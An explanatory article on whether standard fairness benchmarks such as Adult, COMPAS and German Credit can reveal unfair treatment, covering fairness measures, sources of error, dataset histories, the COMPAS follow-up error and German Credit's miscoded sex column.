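# Can standard fairness datasets such as German Credit reveal unfairness?

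## What does it mean for a dataset to reveal unfairness?

Fair classification is the study of how yes-or-no prediction models can treat demographic groups equally. A bank may use such a model to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a court may use one to predict whether the police will arrest a defendant again. Researchers have proposed many definitions of equal treatment and methods for achieving it, and they test both on a few public datasets. The most common are Adult, which holds US census records on income; COMPAS, which holds records on American defendants and their later arrests; and German Credit, which holds 1,000 credit records from the 1970s.

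Such shared test datasets are called benchmarks, and much of the literature reports large gaps between groups on them. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained many models on these and other datasets, combined the models' predictions, and withheld a prediction wherever the models disagreed too much. The gaps between groups became small in almost every case. This could mean that the models were close to fair all along, or that the datasets are poor tools for detecting unfairness. To decide which, we need to know what a test on a benchmark measures.

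### The steps of an experiment

A researcher begins with a table in which each row describes one person. Most columns hold features, such as income, savings or the length of a loan, which the model uses to make predictions. One column holds the observed label, for example whether the person repaid. Cooper and colleagues avoid the term "ground truth", which many textbooks use for this label, because recorded labels are often unreliable, sometimes more so for one group than for another (label bias). Another column holds the protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age, which the researcher uses to group people and check for unequal treatment.

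Withholding the protected attribute from the model does not guarantee equal treatment. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that the remaining features often contain enough information to predict the attribute.

Next, the researcher divides the rows into a training set and a test set. A training procedure, such as logistic regression or a decision tree, uses the training set to fit a rule that links features to labels. The rule usually gives each person a score between 0 and 1, and the model predicts "positive" if the score reaches a threshold. The threshold is one half if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and one quarter if wrongly predicting "negative" is three times as bad as wrongly predicting "positive".

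The researcher then applies the finished rule to the test set, whose labels were not used in training, and compares predictions with labels separately for each group. A fairness paper reports the difference between the groups as its result.

### Equal by one measure, unequal by another

Suppose a test set holds 200 past borrowers, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. All of them received a loan, so the dataset records who repaid. A positive label means the borrower repaid, and a positive prediction means the model would grant the loan.

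| Group A | Repaid | Did not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model would grant the loan | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Model would refuse the loan | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

| Group B | Repaid | Did not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model would grant the loan | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Model would refuse the loan | 6 | 56 | 62 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose observed label is positive: 60 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label whom the model predicts to be positive. The model would lend to 8 of the 40 people in group A who did not repay and to 14 of the 70 in group B, which is 20 percent in both cases. The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive label whom the model predicts to be negative. This too is 20 percent in both groups, 12 of 60 and 6 of 30.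 (If one divides the false positives by everyone in the group instead, the results are 8 and 14 percent, so the choice of denominator matters.)

Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds, which requires groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The model in the example meets this requirement exactly. They also proposed a weaker requirement, equal opportunity, which concerns only people with the favorable label, so those who repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The model meets that as well. Demographic parity requires groups to receive positive predictions equally often. The model fails this requirement badly, with 56 loans for group A and 38 for group B.

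Researchers disagree about whether this failure matters. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each. They add that the requirement excludes even a perfect model, because a lender who foresaw every repayment would grant 60 loans in group A and 30 in group B. To reach 56 loans in group B, the lender in the example would have to accept at least 26 people who did not repay, and the false positive rate there would rise from 20 to 37 percent.

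*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) collects reasons in favor of demographic parity. If the labels are less accurate for one group, error rates computed from them are wrong too, but demographic parity does not use labels. One may also think that the difference in base rates between groups is itself an injustice, even if the data record it accurately.

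A lender might also care about what share of the people the model would accept actually repaid. In group A, 48 of 56 did, or 86 percent. In group B, 24 of 38 did, or 63 percent. This share is called the positive predictive value, and predictive parity means that it is equal across groups. So on these 200 people, the model satisfies equalized odds exactly but is far from equal by two other common measures.

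The public dispute over COMPAS turned on this point. COMPAS is also the name of the risk-scoring software behind the dataset, and in its case a positive prediction is the unfavorable one: a high risk of re-arrest. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not re-arrested, the software had wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the positive predictive values were about the same for both groups. Both statements were correct. With *p* for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates, the definitions imply that

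FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the groups cannot have equal positive predictive values, false positive rates, and false negative rates all at once. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2016) reports recidivism rates in the COMPAS data of 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for White defendants. If predictive values and false negative rates were equal, the formula relating these quantities shows that this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. A gap in one error rate therefore partly reflects base rates, and one cannot interpret it as a defect of the model without looking at the other quantities.

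### Three claims that a dataset can support

The claim that a dataset "shows unfairness" may be about the records, one model, or the training procedure. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A claim about the records is that the decisions or outcomes in the dataset were themselves unfair. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, look for this directly by fitting a network of statistical dependencies to each dataset. If a path leads from the protected attribute to the label, they infer that the dataset may be biased with respect to that attribute. The loan data above would count as biased by this test, because the base rates are 60 and 30 percent. But such an association can have many causes. The same counts could arise if the bank gave group B harsher terms that made repayment harder, if it recorded their late payments more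 strictly, or if people in group B had lower incomes for reasons unrelated to the bank.

Mitchell and colleagues draw a related distinction between data that misrepresent the world, through unrepresentative samples or faulty measurement, and data that accurately record an unjust world. Better measurement can correct only the first kind. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can produce the same joint statistics of labels, groups and predictions even though one seems fair and the other doesn't, so no test that uses only those statistics can tell them apart. Supporting a claim about the records therefore requires knowing how they were produced, which a benchmark seldom explains.

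A claim about one model is much easier to check. The researcher trains a model, computes its error rates for each group on the test set, and reports the difference. The researcher takes the labels as given, and the result holds for that model.

Calling a training procedure unfair means claiming that it tends to produce models with a gap between the groups' error rates. If the bank had sampled other borrowers from the same population, the same procedure would have produced a somewhat different model, perhaps with a different gap. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) therefore defines the expected level of discrimination as the absolute value of the average difference between the groups' error rates, averaged over all the training sets that could have been drawn.

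The order of these operations matters. Suppose a procedure produces 100 models, 50 with a false negative rate 8 points higher for women and 50 with a rate 8 points higher for men. Each model has a gap of 8 points, but the procedure's expected gap is zero. A researcher who tested only one model would correctly find that it errs more for one group, but would be wrong to conclude that the procedure disfavors that group.

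Most of the literature tests single models. According to Cooper and colleagues, researchers typically use a handful of random seeds and select a few models by cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set. Newer work often tests single models too. For example, *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents a method that searches for subgroups in which a given model performs differently, and illustrates it on the Adult dataset.

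There is a good argument for this focus, since a bank normally uses one model, and it doesn't help the applicants who are wrongly refused that another sample would have led to the opposite imbalance. Cooper and colleagues themselves note that the average gap across many models may not match the gap of any individual model. The problem arises when researchers use one model's gap as evidence about something wider, such as the dataset, the training procedure, or the need for a fairness intervention (a change to the data, training or predictions meant to reduce a gap).

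### Noise, statistical bias and variance

Dividing prediction error by its source helps explain why models from one procedure can differ so much. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Domingos, 2000) splits a training procedure's expected error into noise, bias and variance, and Chen and colleagues apply the same division to each group separately.

Noise is error that no model could avoid, because the features do not determine the label. If two borrowers have identical entries in every column, but one repays and the other loses a job and does not, no rule based on those columns can predict both outcomes correctly.

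Statistical bias, which has nothing to do with prejudice, is error that remains because the type of model cannot represent the true pattern. Suppose very short and very long loans are risky and those in between are safe. A model that can only fit a straight line to loan length will misjudge some borrowers, no matter how many examples it is trained on.

Variance is error that arises because the model would have come out differently had the researcher trained it on another sample of the same data. It tends to be large when the training set is small and the type of model is flexible. (Debelak uses "bias" and "variance" in another sense, for the average and the spread of one model's errors within a group.)

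With *N*, *B* and *V* for a group's noise, bias and variance terms, the expected gap between groups A and B is

| (*N*<sub>A</sub> − *N*<sub>B</sub>) + (*B*<sub>A</sub> − *B*<sub>B</sub>) + (*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>) |.

For yes-or-no predictions, variance increases error for some people and reduces it for others. Suppose that the best possible prediction for a certain borrower is "will repay". If 70 of 100 models predict this, the majority is right, and the 30 models that differ from it add error. If only 30 models predict repayment, the majority is wrong, and the 30 that differ from it reduce the error.

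The division matters because the remedies differ. More training data can reduce a difference in variance, and a more flexible type of model can reduce a difference in statistical bias. Chen and colleagues prove that when groups differ in noise, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless the researcher measures additional features or makes the predictions worse than the best achievable ones. The differences can also cancel out. If noise adds 4 percentage points to group A's error rate and variance adds 4 points to group B's, the expected gap is zero until more training data reduce the variance.

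### The bootstrap and ensembles

Researchers rarely have a second sample from the same population, so they imitate one with the bootstrap, drawing many new training sets from a single dataset. To make each set, they draw *N* times with replacement from the *N* original cases, giving every case the same chance at each draw (Breiman, 1998, *Arcing classifiers*). Some cases appear more than once and others not at all. With 1,000 cases, a bootstrap sample contains about 632 different ones on average. Cooper and colleagues first set aside a test set, then typically draw 101 such samples from the remaining data and train one model on each. All 101 models make predictions for the same people, so researchers can see how much the results vary, and for whom.

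The bootstrap estimates variance but not the other two sources of error, noise and statistical bias. Measuring those requires knowing the best possible prediction for each person, which is normally unavailable. The bootstrap also reuses the people already in the dataset, so it cannot show how a model would have performed on applicants whom the bank turned away and never recorded.

An ensemble is a set of models whose predictions are combined. In the version that Breiman (1996) introduced in *Bagging Predictors*, each model is trained on a bootstrap sample, and the ensemble outputs the most frequent prediction. This removes much of the variance, since errors peculiar to one sample tend to be outvoted. But when the models split 51 to 50 on a person, the vote gives little reason to prefer one prediction over the other. Cooper and colleagues therefore measure how often pairs of models agree about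 each person, which they call self-consistency, and let the ensemble abstain when agreement is too low.

### When no gap appears

A test set can also be too small to show a gap that exists. In the loan example, the two false positive rates of 20 percent are based on 40 people in group A and 70 in group B. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between them is almost 16 percentage points. A model with a true gap of 10 points could easily have produced those two tables.

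For this reason, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) recommends uncertainty intervals around fairness measures, but warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for very small samples. The choice of test also matters. When Debelak compared two versions of FairTree on simulated data, both had satisfactory false alarm rates, but one was better at detecting true differences.

A larger test set would narrow the margin of error, but it would not correct labels that are wrong for one group or add people who never entered the data. So if a model shows no gap on a benchmark, the model may be fair, or the benchmark may be unable to reveal the gap.

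## Which datasets serve as benchmarks, and what do Adult and COMPAS record?

Whether a benchmark can reveal a gap depends on what its columns record, so we need to know which datasets researchers use. The broadest count is in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, by Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022). They searched the proceedings of seven conferences on machine learning, data mining, computer vision and algorithmic fairness, and of some specialist workshops, from 2014 to June 2021. They kept articles with terms such as "fair", "bias" or "disparate" in the title, then discarded by hand those that used the words in another sense, such as work that corrected for selection bias only to improve accuracy. In the remaining 558 articles, they found 226 datasets that met their criteria.

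### How often researchers use each dataset

Adult appeared in 118 of the articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. Only six other datasets appeared in ten or more, including Communities and Crime (26), Bank Marketing (19) and Law School (17). More than 100 datasets appeared just once, partly because some are not public.

Adult's share is only 21 percent partly because the 558 articles include work on images, text, search results and recommendations, for which a table of incomes is no use. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covers only methods for reducing gaps in classification, and 77 percent of the publications with experiments in that survey used Adult. Even in this narrower field, 59 of the 81 datasets appeared in only one or two publications.

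In a more recent count from software engineering, German Credit appears more often than COMPAS. For *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) searched a large index of academic papers for "software" and "fairness", most recently in September 2025, and selected 95 studies from 1,722 results.

| Survey | Papers counted | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
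| Fabris and colleagues | 558 on algorithmic fairness of all kinds | 118 (21%) | 81 (15%) | 35 (6%) |
| *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* | 324 with experiments on reducing gaps | 249 (77%) | 166 (51%) | 97 (30%) |
| Nepomuceno and Petrillo | 95 on software fairness | 48 (51%) | 30 (32%) | 37 (39%) |

The table shows that the same three datasets recur wherever researchers test classifiers on tabular personal records. It does not show a trend, because the surveys cover overlapping years and different fields. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) cites an earlier finding that 90 percent of fairness papers use no more than three datasets.

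Many papers from 2026 still choose their datasets the same way. *CAFP* (2026) presents a method for adjusting a finished model's predictions and tests it on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) uses the same three and calls them standard. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) replaces Adult with a dataset on student performance but keeps the other two.

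Some researchers have started to use a wider range of datasets. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses newer census data for its main tests and older benchmarks, including Adult and COMPAS, as a further check. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) uses Adult and COMPAS alongside a newer census task, and *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses most of a collection of 44 datasets. These are only individual examples, but they suggest that researchers are adding to the old benchmarks more often than abandoning them.

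### How these datasets became the standard

German Credit was the first of the three datasets to be used in fairness research. Pedreschi and colleagues used it in 2008 in one of the earliest papers on discrimination in data mining. Calders and colleagues used Adult in 2009, partly because it records protected attributes. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trace this history in *Retiring Adult* and credit much of Adult's later popularity to a 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues, who proposed re-encoding the data so that a model trained on it would satisfy demographic parity. Researchers still use that method as a baseline. COMPAS became a benchmark after ProPublica published its investigation in 2016.

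All three datasets are easy to obtain. Adult and German Credit are in the public UCI Machine Learning Repository, and ProPublica put its COMPAS files online. IBM's AI Fairness 360, a toolkit for measuring and reducing gaps, also comes with all three. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the toolkit's versions so that others can reproduce its results. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) also takes its datasets from the toolkit and states that they need no further cleaning, which is doubtful for COMPAS, as we will see.

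Researchers also reuse popular datasets so that they can compare their results with earlier ones, which makes those datasets more popular. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* advises using at least Adult and COMPAS to allow such comparisons. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) likewise cites the many existing results as a reason to prefer well-known real datasets to synthetic ones.

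In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe how academic publishing reinforces the habit of using familiar benchmarks. Reviewers may reject a paper that omits one. They may also ask for another experiment, which the researchers then have less than a week to run. That is hardly enough time to negotiate access to court records, so they use whatever dataset they can download that describes people and lists their demographic groups.

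Another, better reason to use a familiar dataset, as Fabris and colleagues point out, is that readers can be sure nobody made up the data to suit the method. In their view, the main merit of the three benchmarks is that they come from real human processes, record protected attributes and have different base rates across groups.

An imperfect model cannot satisfy all the common fairness measures when base rates differ between groups, so a researcher will almost always find some gap to reduce in such a dataset. This makes the dataset convenient for demonstrating a method, but a difference in base rates is not evidence that the labels are accurate or that a wrong prediction would harm anyone.

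### Adult and its income task

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted the Adult dataset from a US Census Bureau survey of March 1994 and donated it to the UCI repository in 1996. Each of its 48,842 rows describes one person by 14 features, such as age, education, occupation, race and sex. The label records whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The underlying survey was a good one, with trained interviewers, consenting respondents, and a sample that the Bureau designed to represent the US population. The data have some ordinary faults. About 7 percent of the rows are missing at least one value, people tend to under-report their income in household surveys, and the Bureau capped recorded capital gains at 99,999 dollars to protect some respondents' identities. Ding and colleagues identify the "fnlwgt" column as a weight that the Bureau calculated to make the sample representative,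 rather than a description of the person, but they could not match it exactly to any weight in the original files.

The prediction task is a more serious problem. Kohavi and Becker wanted data for testing learning algorithms and chose income as something to predict. No institution was making a decision about these people. In the earlier loan example, a false negative was a reliable borrower whom the bank would refuse. In Adult, it is someone who earns more than 50,000 dollars but is predicted to earn less, and the error has no consequence for that person.

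Researchers who want to study a decision therefore have to supply one. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which concerns software that screens job applicants, treats an income above 50,000 dollars as the decision to advance a candidate. But earning a high salary is different from deserving an interview. Adult can show that a model recognizes high earners less often in one group. Whether that would be unfair depends on what someone uses the prediction for, which the dataset does not record.

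### Moving the 50,000-dollar threshold

Adult records income only as a yes-or-no label, so it cannot show how much the choice of 50,000 dollars as the threshold mattered. To find out, Ding and colleagues reconstructed the dataset from census records. Adult's documentation refers only to a "1994 Census database", and the survey they identified as its source has more than 400 candidate variables. They matched Adult's 15 columns one at a time, accepting a variable only if every row of Adult had an exact counterpart in the census data. Thirteen columns matched exactly, and country of birth matched almost perfectly. The reconstruction has 49,531 rows, slightly more than the original, and includes each person's income in dollars.

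The 50,000-dollar threshold was high for 1994, when the median income was 26,000 dollars. About 24 percent of people had individual incomes above it, compared with about 12 percent of Black people and 11 percent of women.

This makes accuracy a misleading measure of how well a model serves each group. Ding and colleagues report that a standard logistic regression trained on Adult is correct for 85 percent of people overall, 91.4 percent of Black people and 92.7 percent of women. A rule that predicted a low income for every woman, without using her other features, would be right about 89 percent of the time, so the model's high accuracy for women is weak evidence that it serves them well.

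The false negative rates, by contrast, put Black people at a disadvantage. Ding and colleagues trained a more flexible model, which combines many small decision trees, on their reconstruction. It missed 42.0 percent of the White people who earned more than 50,000 dollars and 53.5 percent of the Black people who did, a gap of 11.5 percentage points.

Ding and colleagues then varied the income threshold from 6,000 to about 70,000 dollars. They trained a new model of the same type at each threshold and measured its accuracy and its violations of demographic parity and equal opportunity. All three measures varied substantially, although the people and their features stayed the same.

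Some of this follows from the definitions. As in the loan example, even a perfect model has a demographic parity gap equal to the difference in base rates. That gap would be close to zero if the income threshold were ten million dollars, because almost nobody in any group earns more, or if it were one dollar, because almost everybody does. The same unequal incomes can therefore produce a large or small gap, depending on the threshold the researcher chooses.

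The income threshold also affected how well interventions seemed to work. Ding and colleagues tried three methods of achieving demographic parity: re-encoding the data before training, constraining the model during training, and setting separate score thresholds for each group afterwards. Achieving parity reduced accuracy considerably more when the income threshold was near 25,000 dollars than when it was near 50,000. When they constrained the training, the violation of equal opportunity rose steadily as the income threshold varied. At high income thresholds, so few people had positive labels that the uncertainty intervals for equal opportunity became very wide, which made the methods hard to compare.

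Ding and colleagues conclude that the usual threshold often understates the problem. A researcher who tests a method on Adult might report that making predictions fairer reduces accuracy only slightly, when the same method applied to the same people would have given a less favorable result with the threshold at the median income. A small gap on Adult is therefore weak evidence that models predict income equally well for different groups. Some researchers have responded by changing the threshold. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), for example, uses a newer census dataset and sets the threshold at the median, about 38,000 dollars.

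### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

Unlike Adult, COMPAS concerns a decision that matters a great deal to the people in the data. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the journalists assembled it. They filed a public records request with the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They then looked up each person's criminal record as of April 1, 2016, matching by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent had errors.

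The software gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction of recidivism, which it defined as a new arrest within two years. It did not count traffic tickets, some municipal offenses or arrests for missing a court date.

ProPublica's main analysis covered 7,214 people. Of the 1,795 Black defendants without a new arrest, 805 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 45 percent. For White defendants the rate was 23 percent, or 349 of 1,488. The false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, at 28 percent, than for White defendants, at 48 percent. When ProPublica counted only high scores as positive predictions, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to receive a false high rating, so the disparity does not come from grouping medium with high.

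Northpointe replied that a positive prediction was about equally reliable for Black and White defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* supports this by plotting the re-arrest rate at each of the ten scores and finding similar values for both groups. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) uses the same file to calculate an accuracy of 64 percent for Black defendants and 67 percent for White defendants. Another objection was that the dataset lacks several of the risk factors that the software uses.

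This last objection matters less for the audit, which examined existing scores, than for later research on the data. Most researchers who use the data train new models to predict re-arrest from the features ProPublica collected. A gap between groups in such a model's predictions is not evidence about Northpointe's software, which had different information.

Papers also differ in how they use COMPAS. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* compares Black and White defendants, using 5,278 rows. *FairSplit* (2026) forms four groups by sex and age. Most studies use the absence of a new arrest as the favorable outcome, but the study of automated hiring uses a low COMPAS score, so its label records Northpointe's assessment of the defendant. Fabris and colleagues note that researchers have no standard way of preparing the data beyond ProPublica's own steps, which are insufficient. Results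 from two papers that use COMPAS may therefore not be comparable, although comparison is one of the main reasons for using the dataset.

### Re-arrest and re-offending

The label in COMPAS records whether the police arrested someone again, while courts want to know whether a person they release will commit another crime. Nobody observes all crimes, and the police do not patrol all neighborhoods equally. If an offense is more likely to lead to an arrest in one group than in another, the data has label bias.

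Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 40 in each group commit another crime. The police arrest 32 of the 40 in group A but only 20 of the 40 in group B. A model that predicts crime perfectly would classify those 40 people in each group as high risk. But a researcher who checks the predictions against arrests would count 8 false positives among the 68 people in group A without a new arrest (12 percent), and 20 among the 80 in group B (25 percent). The researcher would report a gap against group B, even though the model made no mistakes.

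On the same data, a model that predicts arrests perfectly would have both error rates at zero in both groups. It would still classify 32 people in group A as high risk and only 20 in group B, although the two groups behaved the same way. Error rates computed from such labels can therefore show unfairness where there is none and hide unfairness that exists.

Nobody can determine from the dataset alone how large this distortion is in Broward County. Bao and colleagues cite research showing that arrest rates vary with the race of the offender even for violent crime, where one might expect the police to be most consistent. Surveys in which people report their own offenses could help, but ProPublica's data include no such surveys.

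Similar problems affect the features, many of which summarize a person's earlier arrests. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. She recalled that the police there arrested Black men for trivial things, so three past arrests suggested little about a Black man except that he had been living in the city, while three arrests were a bad sign for a White man. A model that receives the number of arrests cannot tell these cases apart unless other features reveal the difference.

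COMPAS lacks outcomes for some defendants, because a defendant who stays in jail has no opportunity to be arrested again. The rearrest label is therefore informative only for people whom a judge released, but the dataset does not clearly indicate who was in jail before trial. The two-year period also includes arrests made after the original case had closed, when the judge's decision about pretrial release no longer mattered.

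### About a thousand people too many

Barenstein found a simpler error that had gone largely unnoticed for three years. ProPublica's records ended on April 1, 2016, so anyone scored after April 1, 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly removed these people if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. The file therefore contains 998 people scored after April 1, 2014, all counted as recidivists.

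Removing these 998 people lowers the number of recidivists from 3,251 to 2,253 and the overall recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. Barenstein recalculated the measures for each group.

| | Black, original file | Black, corrected | White, original file | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Re-arrested within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
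| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction. The false positive rate stays the same because it depends only on people without a new arrest, whom the error did not affect. The false negative rate hardly changes because the extra recidivists had almost the same mix of scores as the others. But the positive predictive values, which Northpointe relied on, fall for both groups, and the gap between the groups grows from 4 to 6 percentage points.

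Barenstein's reassuring result about error rates applies to the COMPAS scores, which Northpointe's software had produced before ProPublica made the file, but not necessarily to models trained on the file. The error multiplied the number of recidivists by about 1.44 and left the number of non-recidivists unchanged. If 41 of 100 similar defendants have a new arrest, and the extra recidivists resemble the genuine ones, the file would show 59 with a new arrest and 59 without. A model that predicts re-arrest whenever the chance exceeds one half would therefore classify people as high risk once their true chance exceeded about 41 percent. This could change its error rates, and by different amounts in different groups.

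Researchers can fix the problem by deleting everyone scored after April 1, 2014, but some start from uncorrected data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, lists as its source the two-year file in which Barenstein found the error.

### Should COMPAS serve as a general benchmark?

Bao and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using COMPAS as a generic example for demonstrating new fairness methods. One reason is that its labels and features contain errors that differ by race, and nobody can calibrate these errors without knowing who really committed a crime. They also argue that better data would not be enough, because judges can ignore a risk score, and some studies suggest that they depart from its recommendation more often for Black defendants. Jurisdictions also choose which scores lead to which recommendation. A model with equal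 error rates could therefore still lead to unequal detention.

They also worry that researchers who know the data only as a benchmark misread it. One of the authors had reviewed several papers that treated a prediction of high risk as the desirable outcome for a defendant because the dataset codes it as "positive". Other papers count a decision to grant bail as favorable, although many defendants cannot afford it and remain in jail.

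A paper about a new algorithm often makes no claim about courts. It may only test whether its method reduces a measured gap by more than an older method does, and any table with a label and a protected attribute will do for that purpose. Such a comparison doesn't need records of real defendants, and Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations for it. For work that does concern criminal justice, they ask researchers who use the data to work with people who know how courts and police produced the records.

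Researchers have been less ready to follow this advice than to accept the criticism of Adult. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested one intervention in eight settings. Citing Ding and colleagues, Narla replaced Adult with newer census data but kept COMPAS as the test for criminal justice.

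## Can German Credit show a difference between men and women?

Researchers often use German Credit to test whether models treat men and women equally, because it has a column that appears to record each borrower's sex. But the original documentation of that column was wrong, and nobody can recover the sex of 310 of the 1,000 borrowers. Even with a correct column, the dataset would be large enough to reveal only very large differences. In some ways it still looks like a better benchmark than Adult or COMPAS, because it concerns a decision that an institution really made and its label does not depend on whom the police arrested.

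### A thousand loans from a south German bank

Walter Häußler used the data in the late 1970s for a doctoral thesis on automated credit decisions. Fabris and colleagues traced the data's history and concluded that the loans most likely came from Häußler's employer, Hypo Bank, which granted them between 1973 and 1975. Hans Hofmann of the University of Hamburg probably passed the records to a European research project called Statlog, and they reached the UCI repository in November 1994.

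Each row describes one loan by 20 features, such as its purpose and duration and the borrower's savings, job and housing. The label records whether the borrower kept to the contract. It is "good" if the borrower paid every installment on time and "bad" for everything from a late payment to a default, so error rates don't distinguish late payers from defaulters. Because the original documentation was unclear, Varley and Belle (2019), in *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models*, mistook the label for someone's assessment of the borrower and suspected that human prejudice had shaped it.

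A bank clerk had already approved all 1,000 borrowers, and the dataset leaves out the applicants whom the bank refused. The data therefore cannot show whether the bank refused women more often than men, or how a model would perform on the refused applicants. Fabris and colleagues note that this gap matters less if a bank uses the model only as a second check on applicants whom a clerk has approved.

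The sample also has a much higher share of bad loans than the bank had. Of its 1,000 loans, 300 are bad, while Szepannek and Lübke report in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* (2021) that the original sources put the bank's share at around 5 percent. Whoever drew the sample included extra bad loans to make the two classes more balanced. If the selection within each class was random, the extra bad loans do not distort a model's false positive and false negative rates, because each rate is calculated from only good loans or only bad loans.

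It does distort any measure that depends on the mix of labels. The odds of a bad loan are 3 to 7 in the sample, roughly eight times the bank's actual odds of about 1 to 19. If a model trained on the sample gives a borrower a 50 percent chance of a bad loan, the real chance would have been about 11 percent. So a researcher cannot estimate the bank's default rate from the data, and cannot measure predictive parity or demographic parity for the bank's actual customers without reweighting the records.

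The loans are also half a century old (one feature records whether the borrower had a landline telephone), which makes them weak evidence about lending today. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), someone also transformed the loan amounts with an unknown formula that preserves their order but not their size, so a loan with twice the recorded amount need not have been twice as large. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bank's profit by multiplying these amounts by the duration of the loan and an interest rate, but the results do not correspond to real money.

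### What the codes for sex and marital status mean

In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping compared the data with German-language sources and found serious errors in the code table, which explains what the codes in the file mean. Szepannek and Lübke count eleven features that needed correction. For example, the old table defined the last code for checking accounts as "no checking account", but those borrowers had at least 200 marks in their account or had been receiving their salary there for at least a year. This error made people without an account look like the safest borrowers. In the 700 records that Szepannek and Lübke used for training, only 10.5 percent of borrowers with this code had bad loans, compared with 45.2 percent of those who really had no account.

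Most of these errors make no difference to a model's predictions, because the model uses only the codes, not their descriptions. An error in the protected attribute is more serious, since the researcher has to know who belongs to which group. German Credit records sex only in a column that combines it with marital status, and the old table described that column incorrectly.

| Code | Borrowers | Original description | Corrected description | Sex according to AIF360 |
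|---|---|---|---|---|
| A91 | 50 | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men | Male |
| A92 | 310 | Divorced, separated or married women | Divorced, separated or married women, and single men | Female |
| A93 | 548 | Single men | Married or widowed men | Male |
| A94 | 92 | Married or widowed men | Single women | Male |

The last column of the table comes from the code of IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit (AIF360). The toolkit creates a column for sex from the old descriptions and by default removes the original column, so a user may never see the codes. Sex and age are its default protected attributes for this dataset. In the corrected table, only 92 borrowers, all single, are certain to be women, and the toolkit classifies all of them as men.

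Nobody knows how many of the 310 borrowers with code A92 were women. The total number of women could be from 92 to 402, leaving aside widows, whom the code table does not list in any female category.

This uncertainty makes it impossible to interpret a measured gap. Let *f* be the share of women among the 310 borrowers in the "female" group. In the "male" group, 92 of 690 are women, or 13 percent. Suppose that a model's true error rate is *g* points higher for women than for men, and that marital status makes no difference to it. The researcher would then measure a gap of

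(*f* − 0.13) × *g*.

If half of the 310 are women, a true gap of 10 points would look like a gap of less than 4 points. If fewer than 13 percent are women, the measured gap would have the wrong sign. In reality, marital status may well affect the error rate too. For example, single men are probably younger than married men, so a gap between the two coded groups could be due to age.

Dropping the 310 ambiguous records does not help either, because it leaves 92 women, all single, and 598 men, all of whom are or have been married. Any difference between the two groups could be due to sex or marital status, and we cannot separate the effects using these data.

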